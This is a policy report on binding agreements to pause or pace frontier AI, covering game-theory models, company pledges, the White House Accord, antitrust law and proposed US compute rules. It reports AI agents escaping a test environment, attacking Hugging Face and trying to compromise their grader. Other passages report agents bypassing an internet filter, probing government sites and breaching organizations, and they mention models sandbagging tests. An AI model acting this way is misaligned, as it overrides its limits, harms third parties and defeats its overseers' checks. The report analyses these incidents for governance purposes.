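# Binding Commitments for AI Development: Pause Agreements and the Delegation of Control to AI Systems

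## What makes a commitment binding, and what an AI pause would limit

A binding commitment on AI development is a promise by a company or a state to limit what it builds, where others can detect a breach and a breach has a legal, material or technical consequence. Most proposals concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A pause would temporarily stop the training of more capable frontier models and leave existing models in use. Pacing would slow that training without necessarily stopping it. Supporters of such limits fear that AI systems will soon become too capable for anyone to control, or that malicious users will turn them into weapons. Competition makes these limits hard to adopt, because a developer may want everyone to slow down but not want to slow down alone.

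In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It said that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the tools for coordinating a slowdown do not exist yet, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of its rival OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, the usual game-theory term for it. Several theorists think the term is wrong. The dispute matters in practice because cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties, while in a closely related game it requires only trust.

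### Two developers

In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose to pause or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. A sincere promise from B would not help, because A gets its highest payoff by racing while B pauses.

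A penalty L on any developer that inspectors catch racing changes these payoffs. If they catch a racing developer with probability q, the penalty lowers the expected payoff from racing by qL. Racing then yields 4 − qL against a rival that pauses and 1 − qL against a rival that races, while pausing yields 3 and 0. In both cases pausing is at least as good when qL ≥ 1, so the pause holds. At exactly 1 a developer is indifferent, so a cautious drafter would want a margin. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, L must be at least 2. If they catch one in ten, L must be at least 10, and if they catch none, no penalty is large enough.

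Courts can impose a penalty of that kind on a company, but Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that anyone can impose one on a great power. They argue that when a state believes its survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states will change how it ranks the possible outcomes.

They also doubt that states need one. Suppose that racing alone gives 2 instead of 4, because a catastrophe would hit the racer too. A developer that expects its rival to pause now gets 3 for pausing and 2 for racing, so it pauses. A developer that expects its rival to race still gets 1 for racing and 0 for pausing, so it races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. If A puts the probability that B will pause at t, pausing gives A 3t on average and racing gives 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. A therefore pauses when t is at least one half,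 even without a penalty.

Game theorists call this second game a stag hunt, a coordination game or a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between the United States and China to superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) would be one. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table seems to swap the other two payoffs, but the reading that fits their argument gives a lone racer 2 and a lone cooperator 0. The trust a state needs in order to hold back then falls to a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They therefore think verification can be far from perfect and still suffice. In their account, it raises each side's confidence in the other without changing the payoffs.

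Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the gain from arriving first compares with the risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the condition for two equal countries. The first to build the technology gets A and the other gets B. A country that proceeds carefully against an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a harm of c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, while mutual caution becomes stable if c is larger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the threshold is c = 2. Mutual acceleration stays stable however large c is, because a country cannot reduce the harm by holding back while its rival accelerates.

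The forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* expresses the same turning point as a probability. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, trust can sustain a pause once the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 percent. If catastrophe is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. A commenter objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to extend his own life might value winning far more than these ratios imply.

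The developers may also not want a pause at all. In the payoffs of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careful players earn 59 in total over the race, and two reckless players earn 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Unless the players put the risk of disaster above about 13 percent, they expect to do better when both are reckless than when both are careful, so they face no dilemma.

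Modelers chose all of these payoffs, and nobody has measured them. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but a government that puts the risk at 1 percent may face a rival that puts it at 30 percent. Real rivals are also unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard and finds cases in which the leader does best to pause while the laggard, with a small chance of overtaking, does best to race.

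There is a further reason to expect the harsher game among companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that a catastrophe would destroy every company's stake, yet each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. In his model, three racing companies cover the last stretch of development in 18 months, and a common limit on the computing power they put into research would extend that to 69 months. He took the 18 months from a published scenario and fitted the model to it, so only the 69 is a result, and it depends on his other assumptions. A company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than the common limit would, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

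### The five parts, and what holds them in place

Any commitment has five parts: what it limits, what triggers the limit, how others check compliance, what follows a breach, and how the limit ends. The quantity q stands for how others check compliance, and L stands for what follows a breach.

Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has most of the elements of a binding commitment. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each side declares its computing hardware, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training takes place only in audited clusters. In Gan's own formal model of a pause between two states, when one state breaches the agreement, the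 other resumes development if it finds out in time.

Many proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop frontier development, from a "Halt", the decision to use it. They favor both, but think that even people who reject a halt should want the capacity. "Pacing the Frontier" requests only the capacity. OpenAI more or less did the same in June 2026, when it called for an international organization that could slow frontier development "when needed" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

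The proposals differ just as much in how a pause would end. Plan A sets an end date. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, and strong public support. Barnett and Scher would end a halt when the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophic risk, which they allow could take decades. A fixed date can arrive before the safety research is finished, while a condition requires someone to judge whether it has been met.

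Commitments with the same five parts can differ greatly in strength. A company that breaks a voluntary promise damages its reputation but faces few other consequences. The pauses that some companies announced in 2026 are voluntary promises, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed that September (US officials now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan observes that it sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI.

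A contract is stronger, because the other party can sue. However, it binds only those who sign it, and competition law in many countries restricts agreements between rivals to hold back production. A statute covers every developer in the country, willing or not, and regulators and courts impose the penalty, but foreign developers can carry on. A treaty can bind several countries, but no higher authority can force a major power to comply, so the consequence of a breach is usually whatever the other parties do, from imposing sanctions to resuming the race to develop AI. Rivals have made such agreements work. Gan cites the limits on American and Soviet strategic arms and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, and notes that each relied on terms the parties could check.

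Unlike these, a technical constraint makes the breach itself difficult. For example, a chip might have a built-in limit that blocks training runs above a certain size. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that an agreement based on verification alone is likely to be more stable than one that locks chips, provided the verification works. Under a verification agreement, either side can leave quickly, so the honest side can also restart quickly once it detects a breach. Under a chip lock, a state that secretly defeats the lock on its own chips could build a long lead while its rival's chips stay locked.

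### Which part of AI development a rule can reach

Developers build a frontier model from specialized chips, algorithms and data. In training, the chips repeatedly run the data through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. In inference, the finished model produces outputs, such as answers to users or computer code. Both use the same supply of compute, which means the chips and the data centers and electricity that run them. A company divides its compute among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer.

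Compute is easier to regulate than algorithms or training data. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, deny access to it and count it. Algorithms are hard to quantify, and there is no objective standard for the amount and quality of training data. Most proposals therefore apply rules to training runs above a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

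The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that total, so a developer would need nearly 1,300 such chips at full use to finish in three months. A project of that size would show up in purchase records and electricity bills. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review mostly set lower thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

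FLOP is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, though. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, but this pattern may not always hold. As algorithms improve, developers can achieve the same result with less compute, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable models each year. Some researchers want officials to revise it every couple of months. Experts also disagree about whether the count should include compute used for inference or to improve a model after its main training run.

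A pause on training would still allow many other AI activities. Customers would keep using existing models, with whatever danger those models already carry, and safety research could continue. Companies would also keep building data centers unless the agreement covered chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, there would be sixteen times as much compute at the end of a two-year pause as at the start.

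### Automated AI research

The case for acting soon rests largely on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Much AI research is software engineering, so a model that programs well speeds up work on its successor, which then speeds up work on the next model. "Pacing the Frontier" states that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

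The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, 1.5 years would separate an AI that fully automates software engineering from one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports. In Gan's version of the same path, progress speeds up, with the first half taking about 15 months and the second about 3. A government that waited for clear signs of danger might have only a few months left to negotiate, install inspectors and agree on what to count.

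The estimate is a judgment, and the signatories disagree about how to respond to the concern. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wants the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government intervenes.

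### Delegating control

Delegating control means giving AI systems authority over decisions that people used to make, such as which experiments a company runs, when a weapon fires, or whether a party has broken an agreement. A manager who reads an AI system's advice and then decides has kept that authority, at least until approval becomes a formality. Automating AI research moves a company toward delegation and can end in a handoff, in which the company gradually transfers its research, including high-level decisions, to AI agents.

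An agreement can limit delegation itself. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes one about a defense minister negotiating with his country's main rival over autonomous weapons. His country's labs already fly prototype drones that find and kill targets without human confirmation. If both states keep to a verifiable limit, they stay at rough parity and run less risk of accidental escalation. If one state presses ahead while the other holds back, it gains a decisive advantage in the air. The incentives are the same as in the first two-developer table, except that each side is deciding whether to let weapons kill without human confirmation instead of whether to go ahead with a training run.

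An agreement can also delegate its enforcement to AI systems. Katzke and Futerman describe an old difficulty in arms control, where inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without learning secrets that threaten the inspected state's security. An AI system that read a rival's training records and reported only whether they complied might ease that difficulty, and in the two-developer example it would raise q. A system with the power to shut down chips after a breach would also make L harder to escape. The parties would then have let the system decide whether a breach had occurred, and a state whose data centers were shut down by mistake would need a person with the authority to turn them back on.

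## Restraint by the companies themselves

The main argument for starting with the companies is that they can stop their own training runs within days, without waiting for a treaty, an inspector or a new law. Their engineers watch a model's behavior during training, long before outsiders can examine it. They can also shut down one risky experiment and leave the rest running, whereas a compute threshold applies to all large runs alike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to regulate frontier companies, but because laws take time, he wants the companies to set common standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

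One company's restraint may also spread to others. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei describing how. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters.

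### What company leaders have proposed

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to build the missing tools. They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their companies to anything. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". He said the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. According to The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

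On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives his reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and safety research was not keeping up. Then in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers still have much to learn from current models.

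Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside specialists with the same kind of access to a company as its employees. They would report incidents and check whether the company follows its stated safety practices. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. A company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals, and Anthropic promised to do so whatever the others did.

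Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight gives the example of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to obtain specified alignment certifications before developing or deploying it further. The companies could also restrict training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, governments would try to extend the coordination to authoritarian states, and this would require inspections.

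Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

The evaluators have not received everything that Amodei and Altman promised. According to thezvi, the companies have let them in but not given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property. The evaluators' independence is also in question. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but a contract this large gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic as a client. Even an independent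 evaluator could only report what it found. In the two-developer example, evaluators raise q, the chance of catching a breach, but do not change the penalty L.

### Promises to stop

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, had already promised to stop under certain conditions when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The signatories also agreed to publish their safety plans before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In its statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed these commitments but wrote that governments needed to enforce the transparency of the plans.

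The Seoul text has a limit and a trigger, two of the five parts of a commitment. However, each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite its plan, as Anthropic did.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the complaints of Nathan Calvin, a critic who considers the change an abandonment of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

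The new condition makes sense for a company that expects less careful rivals to take the lead if it stops. In his September essay, Amodei similarly argues that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But the condition also means the pledge lapses when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic may rarely have the lead that would oblige it to pause.

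Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build AI safely. He believes they can, and in the same sentence he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project). His promise includes no threshold that an outsider could check. The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

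### The pauses of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful results. It also paused work on its next model, Astra, and slowed its other development. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported that the pause covered reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

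In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests. The next month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pause to an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any inference in which those models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI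 said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It is unclear whether training has resumed.

Anthropic next delayed a model without an incident prompting it. The company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next frontier model, and it moved the start of training from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

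These pauses support the claim that companies can act quickly and choose narrow targets. They also depended heavily on the companies' own judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to stop and when to restart, and no outsider could have kept the work on hold. Most of the pauses began after a model had done something dangerous.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial in an industry where rivals are months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up half of that lead. A delay can take away much of a company's lead and still be much too short for the safety research. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

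Restraint may also become harder for Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public. New shareholders may object to delays that reduce revenue. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has more freedom than an ordinary company to put its mission ahead of profit, but that status does not require it to slow down.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that it describes:

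- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives the reports.

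In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) analyzes the Accord's wording. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can negotiate agreements that require companies to reduce those risks. By law, the agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. The official would strike both "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only near the end of the Accord, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices.

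The companies make a firmer statement in the closing lines, where they write that they "are committed to" implementing the controls and audits. A company that never hired an auditor would clearly have broken its word. Even so, the Accord does poorly on the CFIUS test. The four layers set no maximum level of risk, so a company could adopt them all without becoming much safer. An external auditor allows some verification, but the reports go to the company's own board. Nothing in the document legally compels a company to act, and Trump himself spoke of "a tremendous self-policing aspect".

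The Accord also does not limit the pace of development. That suits the president, who, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, had already rejected a slowdown.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

In the United States, an agreement between companies to slow development could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explains, courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, including price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output, without considering whether they also did some good. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. If a court classed an agreement to slow development as a bare restriction on output, the agreement would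 probably be illegal even if the companies justified it on safety grounds.

Such an agreement might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 case that Holland & Knight cites, a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding among engineers by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition and does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they said competition was making their products dangerous.

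The companies would have a better chance in court if they funded safety research together and each set its own development schedule. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research partial protection. But an agreement limited to joint research would not slow any of them down. Amodei acknowledges the antitrust problem in a footnote to his September essay, where he suggests "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

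The Accord's provision for regular meetings is not such a waiver. The companies promise to discuss safety standards and best practices, but the published terms contain no exemption from antitrust law, and a president's approval would not create one. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had conspired to raise prices argued that government officials knew of their program and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain it. The Justice Department could choose not to prosecute the AI companies, but state governments and private parties could still sue, and private parties who win can recover three times their losses. The companies therefore run much less risk by comparing safety tests at the meetings than by agreeing on how fast to train.

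Critics of pacing want to keep this obstacle. *The American Conservative* argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel, because large companies could afford the new requirements and newcomers could not. A waiver could reduce that danger by listing exactly what the companies may agree on, such as a cap on training compute, and leaving out prices and customers.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways to organize a pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities in testing. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions, or have one auditor test all their models and agree to pause if any model failed. The law could also require the tests and the pause. The antitrust risk is greatest when developers agree with one another, whether on a collective promise or a shared auditor. A legal requirement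 largely avoids this risk because each developer would be obeying the law.

### Conditional pledges

People who would stop if others did may still refuse to go first. A conditional pledge solves this problem because it takes effect only once enough others have signed. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on an online forum, applies the idea to individual researchers. Each signatory would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab signed the same promise. The author leaves both numbers open. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything but safety research.

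A website would confirm where each signatory worked and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. It would publish the number of signatories at each lab, without naming the labs. The author thinks these totals could influence governments even if the pledge never took effect, because the signatories would have shown they were willing to risk their jobs.

In the two-developer table from the previous section, a developer that pauses alone gets 0. Under a conditional pledge, a developer that signs alone keeps racing and gets 1, so it loses nothing by signing first. If both sign and keep the pledge, each gets 3, but either could get 4 by secretly racing while the other pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pledge would therefore still need inspections and a penalty, though in the stag hunt, where racing alone yields only 2, both developers would keep it without a penalty.

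The numbers in the researchers' pledge are hard to choose. With a small N, the walkout may hardly slow the labs, but with a large N, the pledge may never take effect, since a single lab that falls short can block it. The author suggests including seven labs, two of them Chinese. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would reach it would be about 8 percent. Leaving out the Chinese labs would raise that to about 17 percent, but those labs could then continue while the others slowed.

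Signatories could also lose their jobs, and those on some US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The author has not found a way to verify a work email address without some risk of alerting the employer.

One commenter estimated that the labs he trusts least were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would fail unless researchers from xAI joined. He also suggested that progress might depend more on computing resources than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The author replied that the labs still need their researchers but agreed that the opportunity may be closing. A walkout would also not remove Anthropic's model Claude, which by the company's own measure already "leads" 26 percent of its AI development work.

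## Limits set by one country's law

A national law avoids the antitrust problem and binds even the companies that would never sign a pledge. Supporters want to start with the United States. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023. American courts and regulators have jurisdiction over all of these companies, whereas a treaty would need the consent of at least one other government.

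One detailed plan is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group wrote it in about a week, in response to "Pacing the Frontier", and calls its proposals tentative. In the group's AI 2040 plan, an international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation, but here the group suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. It believes the US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, though it says some measures may need an act of Congress.

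### Four rules for American developers

The simplest rule in the plan, which the group sees as a stopgap, is a temporary pause enforced through compute. Companies could use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers, so they would keep earning revenue but could not train anything new. A company that expected the rule could generate large amounts of training data beforehand, and its engineers could keep making inference more efficient during the pause.

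A milder version sets minimum shares of a company's compute for particular uses. For example, at least 70 percent would go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check that the customers were real. A company could still cheat by having a friendly customer produce training data with its model and buying the data back, or by training on records of customers' use. The group would ban both practices. It thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might replace the auditors if penalties were harsh enough.

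The safety share is harder to check, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would then pay the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors. However, companies would be reluctant to use their best algorithms in experiments they had to publish, and the research might have little relevance to their most advanced models. The group would let auditors approve some secrecy. It would also start the share at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

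Officials would adjust the shares after measuring how capable each company's models were, including unreleased ones. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but the group expects auditors to detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research records. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, however, argued on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

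The law could restrict which models do AI research instead of dividing up compute. A company could use a model for this research only if the model's training had finished at least nine months earlier. Auditors would examine what each model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Companies could abuse an exemption for safety research by disguising other work as safety research, and the group would drop the exemption if they did. The public would probably get to use a new model before the model was used to develop its successor. If progress is slow, the rule would also barely hinder research, because a nine-month-old model would be almost as good as a new one. People who doubt that automated research will cause a sudden acceleration might therefore accept the rule.

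The group's preferred rule limits risk directly. Each company would present a safety case, a structured argument that its operations are safe enough. Several outside assessors would then estimate the chance that the company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would average their estimates and could require a company to stay below, say, 1 percent a month. Unlike a speed limit, this rule would reward precautions such as withdrawing a model that tried to pass its own goals to its successor, or choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor.

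The 1 percent figure comes from an example in which full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation reduces that to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run an independent 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. A slowdown lengthens that period, and over 30 months the same 1 percent cap would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a monthly cap just under 0.6 percent. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

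Nobody has a reliable way to estimate such risks, so a company could most easily evade a risk cap by persuading the assessors that its models were safe. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias. Compute shares are a cruder measure, but an auditor can verify them, and bribery is easier to expose when the rule is clear. The group would begin with the simple rules and move to a risk cap once competent assessors exist.

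Its members agree that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start it now, but all would immediately test moderate measures, such as a safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

### Preparing to slow down without deciding to

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the government to prepare for pacing but does not think the evidence justifies pacing yet. Officials would first identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks.

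IFP gives examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Another is an AI system designing a biological weapon that someone could make cheaply with commercial equipment. A third is misbehaving models causing more than a set amount of damage in a given period. These events would be easier to recognize than a 1 percent monthly risk, but by the time one occurred, the dangerous capability would already exist. Another possible threshold is how fast models improve, which could give an earlier warning.

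Crossing a threshold would also not stop anything automatically. It would lead the government to consider moving resources, and IFP writes of "incentivizing" companies to cooperate. That leaves much more discretion than the AI Futures Project's rules, under which a company that exceeded its limit would be breaking the law. The caution is deliberate. In Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the plan's authors say they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, particularly if the government carries it out badly. They want any intervention to meet five criteria:

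- It targets only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

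Most of the 23 recommendations would therefore be useful even without a slowdown. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and to let it place staff inside frontier companies. CAISI would also write guidelines for a period of very rapid progress, including risk thresholds and required levels of human oversight. Other recommendations cover defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics, tighter controls on chips, and talks with China about shared guidelines.

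Several recommendations would fund technology for checking how data centers use their chips. IFP thinks the United States could enforce domestic limits today through the threat of legal action, but that international limits would need better tools. It warns that without them, governments might have to shut down data centers even if they only wanted to restrict a few dangerous activities.

### What existing laws can stop

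The European Union has the strongest powers over finished models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. But the Act generally does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could not order a company in California to stop training a model, though it could keep that model out of Europe.

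State laws in the United States mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make frontier companies publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither law lets officials halt a training run. IFP notes that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

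The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that safety tests and disclosure cost very little compared with a training run. Laws that require them are therefore unlikely to make the United States lose its lead, but for the same reason they will not slow its companies down.

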